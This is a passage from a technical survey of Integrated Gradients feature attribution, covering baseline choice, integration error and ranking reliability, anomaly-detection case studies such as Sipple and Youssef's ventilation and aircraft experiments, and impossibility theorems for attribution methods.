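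What the proof needs is a continuous gradient. The two long sides are then close together at every point, so the partial derivatives along them are close too. The theorem's conclusion follows, and the conditions about equal distances and equal scores become unnecessary. Lundstrom and colleagues also give a rate. If no partial derivative for dimension i exceeds M in size and the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, then the attribution of i is Lipschitz with a constant of at most

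M + (width of the permitted range of xᵢ) × L / 2

This constant can still be large for a smooth model that bends sharply. One example is the smoothed minimum from the comparison with other measures of influence, with the anomaly again at (0, 0). Moving the baseline's second coordinate by 0.02, from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99), changes the attributions from about 0.62 and 0.38 to about 0.38 and 0.61, which reverses their order.

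Continuity means that a small enough change in the baseline changes each attribution only slightly, but that can still swap the ranking of two attributions that are nearly equal. Sipple and Youssef want the theorem to show that nearby baselines lead a technician to the same diagnosis. Continuity doesn't guarantee this, because a diagnosis is a discrete choice and can change even when the attributions it is based on hardly do.

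### Averaging over baselines

Another response is to use many baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline to "missingness", or what it means for a feature to be absent. Different baselines define absence differently. Expected Gradients averages the IG attributions over baselines drawn from a distribution, usually the training data. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the averaged attributions add up to the score at the input minus the average score of the baselines, so a form of completeness still holds.

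The ranking then depends on the mix of baselines. In the two-mode illustration, drawing equally from both modes gives [0.5, 0.5], a tie that neither mode gives on its own. If 70% of the baselines come from the mode of b, the average is [0.3, 0.7] and x₂ ranks first. So the ratio of heating days to cooling days in the training data could determine which sensor an engineer checks first, regardless of the fault.

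Averaging attributions over baselines can rank a dimension first that no single baseline ranks first. Let F = 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ at (1, 1, 1). The baseline (0, 0, 1) gives (6, 5, 0), and the baseline (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 5, 6). The average is (3, 5, 3), so x₂ ranks first although it came second under both baselines. But if one dimension ranks above another under every baseline, it also ranks above it in any weighted average. It is therefore useful to count how often each pair of dimensions keeps its order across baselines, since the average doesn't show this.

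*FRInGe* (2026) divides attempts to make baselines less arbitrary into averaging, constructing a set, and weighting the candidates. Shapley Integrated Gradients constructs a set by sampling baselines to approximate the groups of features that Shapley values compare.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose the weighting approach in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*. They object that Expected Gradients gives poor baselines the same weight as good ones. To judge a baseline for a given input, they compute its IG attributions and count how many features they must mask to reduce the model's score to a chosen fraction of its original value. The weight is inversely proportional to that number, so a baseline that needs 5 masked features gets four times the weight of one that needs 20. They report improvements of 10 to 35% over Expected Gradients on their main measures.

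Weighting baselines this way still requires choosing a reference value, because masking a feature means setting it to zero or some other "neutral" value. The weights also favour baselines whose top features lower the score most when removed together, so they favour treating influence as the effect of removal. That is reasonable if the analyst cares about removal. Tran and colleagues speed up the search by assuming that masking more features keeps lowering the score, which fails for any model in which some features lower the score.

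Sipple and Youssef mention Merrick and Taly's suggestion to group the baselines by the attributions they produce, which suits the two-mode problem better. An analyst could then report [0, 1] and [1, 0] as two explanations, one for each normal mode, instead of blending them.

### Estimating the integral

Even with a fixed baseline, the ranking can depend on how software estimates the integral. The software divides the line into m steps and averages the gradients at one point in each. The table shows the results for the worked example with baseline (0, 0, 0) when that point is the right end, the left end or the middle of each step.

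| Rule and number of steps | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right end, 2 | 1.250 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 2.375 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| Right end, 3 | 1.037 | 0.519 | 0.500 | 2.056 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| Right end, 4 | 0.938 | 0.469 | 0.500 | 1.906 | x₁, x₃, x₂ |
| Left end, 4 | 0.438 | 0.219 | 0.500 | 1.156 | x₃, x₁, x₂ |
| Middle, 2 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.500 | 1.438 | x₁, x₃, x₂ |
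| Exact | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1.500 | x₁, x₃, x₂ |

With two or three steps, the right-end rule ranks x₂ above x₃ because it samples the rising derivative too late. Four steps give the true order. The left-end rule samples the derivative too early and needs six steps to put x₁ first, while the middle rule needs only two.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) gives an approximate upper bound on the error of the left-end rule: half the sum, over all steps, of the integrand's absolute slope times the squared step length. The method then places the points to make this bound small, so steps are short where the gradient changes quickly. The bound leaves out higher-order terms, so the true error can be larger. For x₂ with four equal steps, the bound is 0.094 and the true error is 0.115.

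Real networks need far more steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared attributions at various step counts with those from 300 steps on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and settled on 128. It used the mean absolute difference, which can be small even if a few attributions differ greatly. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, 28% of the number required to use 2,048 points for every reference input.

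### How large a gap has to be

Suppose every computed attribution is within e of its true value. The order of u and v is then certain only if their computed gap exceeds 2e, because one value could be too high by e and the other too low by e. In the worked example, the right-end rule gets the order right from four steps on, but with e set to the largest of the three errors, the gaps don't guarantee the whole order until 16 steps.

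This rule is hard to meet for images. If 10,000 pixels have attributions evenly spaced between 0 and 0.0002, which add up to about 1, neighbours in the ranking differ by only 0.00000002, and a full ranking would need errors below half of that. Identifying the top 100 pixels requires less, because only the gap between the 100th and the 101st has to exceed 2e, and the order within the top 100 can stay uncertain.

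Nobody knows the numerical error e exactly, so analysts often check completeness instead. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any discrepancy in the total equals the sum of the numerical integration errors across all dimensions. Individual errors can be much larger than this sum because errors of opposite sign cancel.

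Numerical errors in the attributions can cancel completely in the total. Let F = x₁² + 2.2x₂ − x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The exact attributions are 1 and 1.2, so x₂ ranks first. With m steps, the right-end rule gives 1 + 1/m and 1.2 − 1/m. The total is 2.2 for every m, as completeness requires, so a completeness check can't detect the errors. But the order is wrong for any m below 10. With four steps, for example, the attributions are 1.25 and 0.95. In the earlier table, by contrast, four right-end steps give the correct order with a total that is 27% too high.

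In the digit network of Liu and colleagues, the completeness error was already below 1% of the change in output with eight steps. Yet on 179 of 1,012 images, all 16,384 routes through the chosen neuron contributed exactly zero, so they could not be ranked. With 16 steps, this happened on 38 images. Presumably the neuron was active only on a short stretch of the line, which the coarse grid missed. On the vast majority of images, the top routes with 64 steps overlapped by more than 90% with those from 512 steps.

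A better check for rankings is to double the number of steps and see which pairs of dimensions change places. This can also miss an error, but it checks each attribution separately.

### Lines that run along a kink

IG is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and using more steps doesn't help. Software still returns numbers because it usually sets the derivative of max(0, z) at z = 0 to 0. The attributions then depend on how the programmer wrote the maximum. They are (0, 1) for x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) and (1, 0) for x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both results pass the completeness check at any number of steps.

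Moving the baseline to (0.01, 0) makes IG well defined and gives all the credit to x₁, but moving it to (0, 0.01) gives all the credit to x₂. Such ties can also occur in image networks. When a plain patch of background is compared with a plain baseline, neighbouring units can have identical values along the whole line from baseline to input, and a layer that takes their maximum must break the tie by convention. If a tiny change in the baseline reverses the order, the analyst should report a tie.

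### What to report with a ranking

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. For IG, the items most relevant to a ranking are the exact score being explained, what counts as one feature, the baseline, the path, the number of steps and the approximation error. They also ask whether the published numbers are signed or absolute, because that choice alone can change the ranking. One of their example reports describes an image classifier explained with a blurred copy of the input as the baseline, using 200 steps, with an error below 1% relative to a 2,000-step calculation.

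The report should give the gaps between the ranked dimensions alongside that error figure, since a 1% error may be negligible for one pair but large enough to reverse the order of another. Pairs whose gap falls within the error margin should be reported as ties. If several baselines were plausible, the report should also give the ranking under each, or at least the share of baselines that agree on the order of each important pair.

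A sufficient report of the worked example could read as follows. We applied IG to F = x₁²·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), along the straight line from the baseline (0, 0, 0), using the midpoint rule with 20 steps. The signed attributions rank the dimensions x₁, x₃, x₂, from highest to lowest. The smallest gap between attributions is about 0.17, and no attribution is off by more than 0.001. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), the order is x₂, x₃, x₁.

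## Ranking and thresholding dimensions in anomaly detection

Sipple and Youssef proposed ordering proportionality for technicians who maintain thousands of networked devices. If a device scores near 0 (anomalous), the technician knows that something is wrong but not where to look, so they also need the few readings that account for the alarm.

*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (Sipple, 2020) describes an anomaly detection system that monitors more than 15,000 climate-control devices and power meters in 145 office buildings. Each device reports between 4 and 20 readings every five to ten minutes, and IG gives each reading a share of the blame for an anomaly. More than 44% of the anomalies led the facilities team to call a technician. This figure probably reflects the detector more than the explanations, since Sipple doesn't compare it with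 the rate when technicians were called without explanations.

### What an order allows and what a sum allows

A ranking is enough to produce a top-k list, which shows the technician the k readings with the largest attributions. Someone has to choose k beforehand, so the list has k entries whether one reading or six account for the alarm.

By completeness, the attributions sum to the score difference, so a cutoff can be a share of that difference and adapt to each observation. One can keep every reading above a minimum share, or the smallest set of readings that together account for 80% of the difference. For a clear anomaly and a normal baseline, the difference is close to 1, so the attributions are already roughly shares. For a borderline observation that scores 0.4, the difference is about 0.6, so an attribution of 0.2 is about a third of it.

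These rules can select different readings for the same fault, as in an example from Sipple and Youssef's appendix. At 11:40 a.m., the hot water supplied to a ventilation unit turned colder. At 11:54, the unit's heating valve, which was fully open instead of half open, had 74% of the blame. By 12:24, the unit had also increased its airflow, and the two readings had 43% and 41%. A top-one list contains a single reading at both times, so a technician wouldn't see the near-tie at 12:24. A 50% cutoff keeps the valve at 11:54 and nothing at 12:24. The 80% rule selects both readings at 12:24, but at 11:54 it adds at least one other reading to the valve.

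The valve correctly opened because the water was too cold, so it wasn't the cause of the fault. Sipple and Youssef advise technicians to look at the earliest anomalous observations, before the device's reactions obscure the cause. Here even the early attributions pointed to a reaction, presumably because the unit didn't report the temperature of its water supply.

Negative attributions make shares of the score difference unreliable for setting a threshold. Suppose three readings have attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to a score difference of 0.9. Their shares are 100%, 56% and −56%. The 80% rule keeps only the first reading, although the second's attribution is more than half as large. Keeping both would account for 156% of the difference. The negative attribution doesn't change how the other two rank, since 0.9 is still greater than 0.5.

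A common remedy is to take absolute values. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares explanation methods on tabular data, divides each absolute attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions. In the example this gives 47%, 26% and 26%. These shares are never negative and sum to 1 apart from rounding, but they are fractions of 1.9, the total size of the upward and downward contributions, rather than of the 0.9 by which the score changed. They also give the same share to a reading that made the device look abnormal and one that made it look normal. It would be clearer to report 0.9 and 0.5 as contributions to the alarm, and −0.5 separately as a contribution against it.

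### The ventilation and aircraft experiments

Sipple and Youssef compared IG with two other explanation methods on a type of detector that Sipple had introduced. Sipple labels all the observed data normal, since anomalies are rare. Random points drawn from a box slightly larger than the range of the data stand in for anomalies. A neural network learns to separate the two groups, and its output is near 1 where observed data are dense. Such a detector can flag an observation even if every reading is within its normal range, for example when a room's temperature stops following its setpoint. This kind of anomaly depends on an interaction between readings, so the choice between IG, removal effects and Shapley values can affect the ranking.

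The ventilation data consist of 406 anomalous observations, with 12 readings each, from a single unit whose temperature sensor failed intermittently. During business hours the airflow was far above its setpoint, the hot water valve was almost fully open and the room temperature was below its setpoint. The aircraft data consist of 448 anomalous observations, with 16 readings each, from the flight recorder of a small plane whose fuel pump partly failed in flight. Fuel pressure, normally between 50 and 80 psi, rose to between 80 and 120 psi. The ventilation detector scored a random normal observation above a random anomalous one with probability 0.99, and the aircraft detector did so with probability 0.94.

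Technicians selected the readings that were relevant for diagnosing each fault. If they selected n readings, the label β gives 1/n to each of them and 0 to the rest. For an explanation B and a device with D dimensions, the attribution error is the mean absolute difference

error = (1/D) × Σ |B_d − β_d|

with the sum running over all the dimensions d.

The two competing methods were SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values, usually by using background data to fill in the dimensions that are not yet switched on. LIME samples points around the input, fits a linear model to F's scores at those points and uses the fitted coefficients as attributions. The table gives the mean errors and standard deviations in percent, along with the error of an explanation that assigns zero attribution to every reading.

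| Data | IG | SHAP | LIME | All zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ventilation unit (12 readings) | 7.5 ± 2.8 | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 13.8 ± 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Aircraft engine (16 readings) | 6.0 ± 1.9 | 7.4 ± 2.8 | 12.8 ± 0.2 | 6.25 |

IG had the lowest error on both datasets, and the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. However, the significance test assumes that the observations are independent, and they come from only two faults. Hundreds of observations of one failing fuel pump provide little evidence about other failures.

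Sipple and Youssef suggest that IG did best because it follows the whole line from the anomaly to the nearest normal observation, whereas LIME stays close to the anomaly, where the gradient may be tiny and noisy. This is plausible, since a detector's score can be very flat near 0. But IG also had a carefully chosen baseline, and Sipple and Youssef don't report which background data they gave SHAP, so some of IG's advantage over SHAP may come from the reference point rather than the method.

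### How to read the attribution error

The error formula divides by the number of dimensions, most of which have a label of 0, so even an uninformative explanation has a small error. Because the labels sum to 1, an explanation that gives zero to every reading has an error of 1/12 (8.3%) on the ventilation data and 1/16 (6.25%) on the aircraft data. IG's error is 0.8 percentage points lower on the ventilation data (7.5%) and 0.25 points lower on the aircraft data, while SHAP and LIME do worse than all zeros on both datasets.

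How bad this is for IG depends on how Sipple and Youssef normalised the attributions, which they don't explain. Their definitions require every attribution to lie between 0 and 1 and the total to be at most 1. Setting every attribution to zero would satisfy those limits but violate completeness, which makes IG's attributions for a clear anomaly sum to about 1.

Suppose, then, that the attributions are non-negative and sum to exactly 1. Credit that goes to the wrong reading now counts twice, once where it arrived and once where it is missing. If m is the amount of credit that matches the label, the error is

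error = 2 × (1 − m) / D

An explanation that misplaces half of the credit therefore has the same error as one that assigns zero to every dimension. Under this assumption, IG's errors correspond to m = 0.55 for the ventilation unit and 0.52 for the aircraft. IG thus placed about half of the credit as the technicians did, which is a respectable result that is not apparent from the comparison with all zeros.

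The same assumption can't hold for LIME. With 16 dimensions, the largest possible error under the formula is 2/16, or 12.5%, but LIME's mean error on the aircraft data is 12.8%. At least some of LIME's attributions must have been negative or summed to more than 1. This can happen because LIME's coefficients aren't constrained by the score difference, so the experiment may have compared numbers on different scales.

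A difference in scale can produce a large error even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose fuel pressure is the only relevant reading, and a method gives it an attribution of 3 and everything else 0. The error is 2/16 = 12.5%, even though the method correctly ranks fuel pressure first. The high errors of SHAP and LIME therefore don't show that they rank the readings worse than IG does.

The labels also don't rank the relevant readings. Sipple and Youssef weighted these readings equally because the technicians found it impractical to say which mattered more. If three of the 12 ventilation readings are relevant, attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to those three have an error of 4.4%. Reversing them leaves the error unchanged, and making them all equal reduces it to zero. The metric can measure how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant readings, but not whether it orders the relevant ones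 correctly, as ordering proportionality is supposed to ensure.

The labels also don't measure influence on F. The technicians chose readings that help to diagnose the fault, without considering how the detector works. Someone who ignored the detector and copied their choices would get an error of zero. If a detector had learned to react to an irrelevant reading, a correct explanation of its score would have a high error. The experiment therefore tests the detector and the explanation together. A technician may care about that combination, but a low error isn't evidence for the theorem, which is true by definition, or for its notion of influence.

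### Fifty-three repairs

A smaller evaluation in Sipple and Youssef's appendix is closer to how a technician would use a top-k list. They used 53 real repairs of ventilation units, which technicians had labelled with the part they replaced or reconfigured. An explanation counted as a success if it identified at least one reading associated with the fault. For example, an explanation for a failed damper had to include the airflow or its setpoint. IG succeeded in 51 of the 53 (96%). In the other two, the repair came long after the initial failure.

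This covers many more faults than the main experiments, and the attributions' scale matters less. But Sipple and Youssef don't say how large an attribution had to be to count, and they tested no other method on these repairs. If two of 12 readings are associated with a fault, three readings picked at random will include at least one of them 45% of the time. A 96% success rate is far above that, but would be less impressive if the explanations usually listed six readings.

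### Does Integrated Gradients explain the wrong quantity?

Idé and Abe (2023) argue in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that IG, Shapley values and LIME are unsuitable for explaining anomalies. They consider a model f that predicts an output y from the inputs x, such as a building's energy consumption from the weather. An observation is anomalous if the prediction f(x) is far from the measured y, so the quantity to explain is the deviation f(x) − y.

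Applying IG to the deviation f(x) − y doesn't help, because the attributions are the same whatever the measured value y is. In the formula, y doesn't depend on xᵢ, so f(x) − y has the same partial derivative with respect to xᵢ as f(x). Idé and Abe illustrate this with f = 2·cos(πx₁)·sin(πx₂) at the input (0.5, 0), where the prediction is 0. The prediction is too low if the measurement is 1 and too high if it is −1, but the attributions are identical. They call such methods "deviation-agnostic".

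The objection doesn't apply to Sipple and Youssef's detector, where F is the anomaly score and takes all the readings as inputs, so no separate measurement drops out. IG divides up the difference in the anomaly score, which is what the technician wants explained. Idé and Abe limit their argument to regression and set the unsupervised case aside.

Even in regression, the proof depends on using the signed deviation. Take f = 3x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the prediction rises from 0 to 4. For f − y, IG gives 3 and 1 for every y. For the squared deviation (f − y)², with y held fixed, IG gives 6 and 2 if y = 1, but −12 and −4 if y = 4, because the squared deviation then falls from 16 to 0. The size and sign of the attributions therefore depend on the measurement y, but their ratio stays 3 to 1 because the squared deviation of a linear model is a function of a weighted sum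 of the inputs. Part of the objection therefore still holds for linear predictors.

Idé and Abe propose a different method, likelihood compensation, which searches for a small change to the inputs that would make the measured output as likely as possible. Their other criticism of IG, that the baseline is arbitrary, does apply to anomaly detectors, although using the nearest normal observation as the baseline makes it less arbitrary.

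### Later comparisons with other methods

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, applied IG to a squared deviation of this kind, the anomaly score of a detector for an industrial wood planer. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal recordings and reproduces abnormal ones badly. Its score is the mean squared difference between a recording and its reproduction. Experts marked the seconds in which they could hear a fault in 46 recordings, and the researchers checked whether the peaks of each explanation fell within them. Plain gradients did best, with an F-score of 0.63 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms).

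IG's attributions were less precise in time, but replacing the sounds they highlighted with the network's reproduction lowered the anomaly score. A map of the squared error at each point of the recording was the most reliable method on both tests. These errors add up to the anomaly score, apart from a constant factor, so they give each point's share of the score without gradients or a baseline.

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compares IG with SHAP on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 53 variables. The network in the study classifies faults instead of giving an anomaly score. For a fault in the reactor's cooling water, both methods rank the same three variables highest, but IG puts the flow of cooling water first and SHAP puts the reactor's temperature first. The choice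 of method would therefore change the result if only the top variable were kept, but not if the top three were kept as a set.

The published attributions for this fault were standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they can no longer be read as shares of a total. Most of the variables have a value near −0.2, which means only that their attributions were below average, not that they counted against the diagnosis.

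The IG and SHAP results differed more for four of the 20 faults. When the composition of a feed stream varied at random, IG pointed to the reactor's cooling water, while SHAP pointed to the compressor's work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water. Gravanis and colleagues judged SHAP to be closer to the root cause because its variables had deviated further from normal. This criterion is weak because a variable can be far from normal without affecting the classifier's decision.

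IG and Shapley values can be expected to agree broadly, since Idé and Abe prove that the two, when averaged over the distribution of the data, agree up to the second-order terms of a Taylor expansion. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) compares feature rankings based on average absolute attributions across many anomalies. The rankings from IG, SHAP and gradients had rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.74 with a ranking taken directly from the detector's parameters, where 1 would mean identical orders. The comparison leaves out anomalies that are visible only in interactions, where the methods can differ most.

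### Finding root causes

Ranking the causes of a fault is much harder than detecting it. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used data from attacks on a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators. A sampling version of SHAP placed only 5.5% of the root causes in its top three, compared with an average of 5.9% for picking three of the 51 at random. Detection errors don't explain the low score, since 95% of the detector's alarms were correct.

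Mishra and colleagues then replaced one sensor's readings at a time with readings from the three most similar normal periods, and averaged the resulting drops in the anomaly score. This method measures the effect of removal against a baseline suited to the circumstances, and it ranked 53.7% of the root causes in the top three. They didn't test IG, but the result supports Sipple and Youssef's emphasis on comparing an anomaly with a similar normal state.

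Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, caused the faults themselves instead of relying on technicians' judgement. They disconnected disks, cut off servers and killed processes in a cloud storage system with 171 readings. They labelled only the readings of the components they attacked, not other readings that changed in response. They used these labels to evaluate rankings of the readings by their contribution to a detector's anomaly score. A ranking that puts the other readings first does poorly, even if those readings changed the anomaly score most.

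One way to separate causes from reactions is to use IG to attribute an outlier to each variable's noise term instead of its raw reading. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) does this with a known graph of which variables affect which, where the noise term is the part of a variable's value that its causes in the graph don't explain. In the ventilation example, a valve that opens because the water is cold would have an ordinary noise term, so it should get little attribution.

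Their method, SIREN, accumulates gradients of an outlier score along random paths from the outlier towards normal data. They compared it with BIGEN, which applies ordinary IG to the noise terms of linear models, and with CausalRCA, which uses Shapley values. The table shows how well each method ranked the true causes in three simulations. A score of 100 means that the method ranked all the true causes first.

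| Simulation | SIREN | BIGEN | CausalRCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random causal graphs | 85.0 | 75.7 | 58.6 |
| Delays in cloud services | 92.1 | 89.4 | 92.2 |
| Delays in a supply chain (first place only) | 92.7 | 56.8 | 77.0 |

Nguyen and colleagues state that SIREN also satisfies completeness, but their formula multiplies each attribution by half the displacement, although the integral already includes the displacement. The proof treats this factor as a constant, but it differs between dimensions. For two independent standard normal noise terms with values 2 and 1 and a baseline of zero, the outlier score (the negative logarithm of the probability density) rises by 2.5. IG divides this into 2 and 0.5. On the same straight path, SIREN's formula gives 2 and 0.25, which sum to 2.25. Both methods rank the terms in the same order here, so a top-k list would not change, but a cutoff based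 on each term's share of the increase would have no basis.

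## Whether a ranking predicts the effect of small changes to the input

An engineer who sees the supply temperature at the top of a ranking may adjust it slightly and expect the anomaly score to respond. A rejected loan applicant may use a list of attributions the same way, to decide which figure to improve. Both want to know how the output changes near the explained input, but IG compares that input with a baseline that may be far away. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) that attributions can be no better than guessing for such questions. The result applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including IG and SHAP.

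### A test with two kinds of error

Suppose a user sees the attributions at an input x, but not the model, and has to say whether the score rises or falls when xᵢ increases slightly. The user may follow any rule, including a randomized one. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" among all models whose score falls, and its specificity is its lowest probability of answering "rises" among all models whose score rises. The same test can be used to ask whether the score changes at all, which matters to someone checking that a model doesn't rely on a dimension it should ignore.

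A user who ignores the attributions and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which sum to 1. Guessing at any other rate gives the same sum, while a perfect rule would reach 2. Bilodeau and colleagues show in Theorem 3.3 that no rule based on the attributions of a complete and linear method can have a sum above 1.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour further away, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the small region in question, because otherwise IG would measure the slopes the user wants to know.

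### Three models with the same attribution

A one-dimensional example shows how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and suppose the user cares about changes to the input of up to 0.1. Each model below has one constant slope from 0 to 0.9 and another from 0.9 to 1.1.

| Slope from 0 to 0.9 | Slope from 0.9 to 1.1 | IG attribution | Effect of raising x by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
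| 0.889 | 2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 1.111 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.333 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 |

All three models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for each. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell the models apart, so they must predict "falls" with the same probability p for all three. The user is then right with probability p on the last model and 1 − p on the first. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

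The construction fixes the model near the input and alters it further away until the attribution takes the desired value. For a positive displacement d, a slope s within a distance δ of the input and a target attribution t, the rest of the line needs the slope

(t − sδ) / (d − δ)

With s = −2, an attribution of 5 requires a slope of about 5.8 on the rest of the line, so the model need not be unusual. For several dimensions, we can add up one such function per dimension. IG then attributes to each dimension the change in its own function, so we can choose every attribution and every local slope separately.

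Taimeskhanov and Garreau give up completeness, which they find overly restrictive, but keep linearity. They start from indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, and combine the explanations of these functions into an explanation of the whole model. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their approach, but giving up completeness doesn't guarantee that a method avoids the limitation the theorem proves. For example, doubling every IG score breaks completeness, yet the doubled scores carry exactly the same information as the originals.

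The theorem limits what a user can infer from a method that satisfies both axioms. The axioms don't conflict, since IG satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But the theorem doesn't imply disagreement. On the models in the table, IG and Baseline Shapley agree exactly, though neither helps the user.

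### Beyond the worst case

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures, so one unfavorable pair of models is enough to make both low. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined how often errors occur. In their Proposition 3.10, the attribution gives the wrong sign for the local effect at least a quarter of the time for a simple family of polynomials. The proof tacitly assumes a baseline mean of zero, so the figure doesn't apply to every baseline an analyst might use with IG.

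The error rate can vary a great deal with the baseline. For example, suppose F = bx + cx², the input is 1, and b and c are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With a baseline of −1, the attribution is 2b, which does not depend on c, and its sign differs from that of the slope at the input about 35% of the time. The signs differ about 10% of the time with a baseline of 0, and less than 1% of the time with a baseline of 0.9.

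Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They retrained ten networks for each dataset and applied the explanation methods to 20 examples, running IG with 20 steps and two baselines. IG and SHAP performed near chance, while plain gradients sometimes did better on the tabular data.

Twenty steps is the low end of what Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so numerical error may have worsened IG's results somewhat. It can't be the main explanation, because SHAP doesn't use IG's integral and did no better. The more likely reason is that the experiments tested small changes. Where the score has saturated, IG still credits the dimensions that raised it, which misleads anyone who uses the attributions to predict the effect of a small change.

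### The order of two dimensions

The questions so far concern one dimension at a time, but the construction also applies to rankings. Bilodeau and colleagues show in an appendix how to set several attributions at once, so any ranking is compatible with any local slopes.

For example, let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Consider two models, each the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. In both models, these functions have slopes 1 and 5 within 0.1 of the input. In the first model, the slopes between 0 and 0.9 are 3.22 and 0.56, so IG gives 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. In the second, they are 1 and 2.78, so IG gives 1 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The models have the same score at the baseline and the same scores near the input, where a small change in x₂ moves the score five times as much as an equal change in x₁. Yet IG ranks the dimensions in opposite orders.

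If IG ranks u above v, that alone doesn't show that a small change in u matters more. Even in the simple worked example F = x₁²·x₂ + 0.5·x₃, IG and the gradient at the input rank x₂ and x₃ in opposite orders.

The IG ranking still predicts the effect of returning an input dimension to its baseline value in these models, even though it is useless for small changes. The models are sums of one-dimensional functions, and for such models IG equals the removal effect exactly. In the first of the two models, returning x₁ to its baseline lowers the score by 3 and returning x₂ lowers it by 1, matching the attributions. Ordering proportionality also still holds, because it does not cover small changes to the input.

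*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because the choice of baseline defines the question. Someone studying a small change could therefore use the slightly changed input as the baseline. If the input and baseline differ in only one dimension, that dimension's attribution is the exact change in score.

The experiments scored answers about the direction or presence of an effect, so they also don't measure how often the order of two dimensions is wrong. A method that gets every sign right could still rank the dimensions badly. Sorting by absolute value could also put the most sensitive dimensions near the top even if many signs are wrong.

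### Zero and positive attributions

Raising a dimension that has a positive attribution can lower the score, even in a linear model. For F = −x with a baseline of 1 and an input of 0, the score rises from −1 at the baseline to 0 at the input, so the attribution is +1, but raising x lowers the score. The attribution is positive because x is below its baseline value. Dividing the attribution by the displacement from the baseline gives the average slope, −1, which has the right sign here. In a nonlinear model, the average slope can still differ in sign from the slope at the input, as in the last row of the table of three models.

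*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) restates the dummy property for the line from baseline to input, where IG gives zero to any dimension that the model ignores along that line. A nonzero attribution that isn't due to numerical error therefore shows that the model depends on the dimension somewhere on the line, although an attribution of zero doesn't establish that the model ignores it.

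The converse fails because positive and negative slopes can cancel. Consider

F = x₁(2x₂ − 1)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). At the point (a, a), the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is 2a − 1, which rises from −1 to 1 and averages zero. IG gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the whole increase of 1. Yet returning x₁ to 0 wipes out the entire score, and near the input the score rises by one unit for each unit of x₁. An analyst who dropped x₁ from the list of relevant dimensions because of its zero would be badly wrong.

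The gradients used to compute IG can reveal this kind of cancellation if one tracks the attribution as it accumulates along the line, not just its final value. In this example, the running total for x₁ falls to −1/4 at the halfway point and then rises back to 0. If the running total stays at zero throughout and the displacement isn't zero, the partial derivative must be zero along the whole line, apart from isolated points. The model then ignores small changes in that dimension there, though it may still respond to the dimension elsewhere. If the displacement is zero, the running total is zero whatever the model does, and one has to look at the gradients themselves.

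A zero also doesn't show whether the quantity matters outside the model. In an example in Raskutti and colleagues, two measurements are always equal and the model uses only the second. IG gives the first a zero, even though that measurement would predict the outcome just as well. Another model that averages the two makes identical predictions on real data, but IG gives both measurements credit.

### What extra knowledge about the model can add

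The impossibility theorem depends on a rich class of models, so a user who knows that the model is simple may be able to infer more. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They assume the user knows the model's class and has seen its score at the input. An explanation is informative if it rules out some patterns of scores that the model could otherwise have given to a random finite sample of other inputs.

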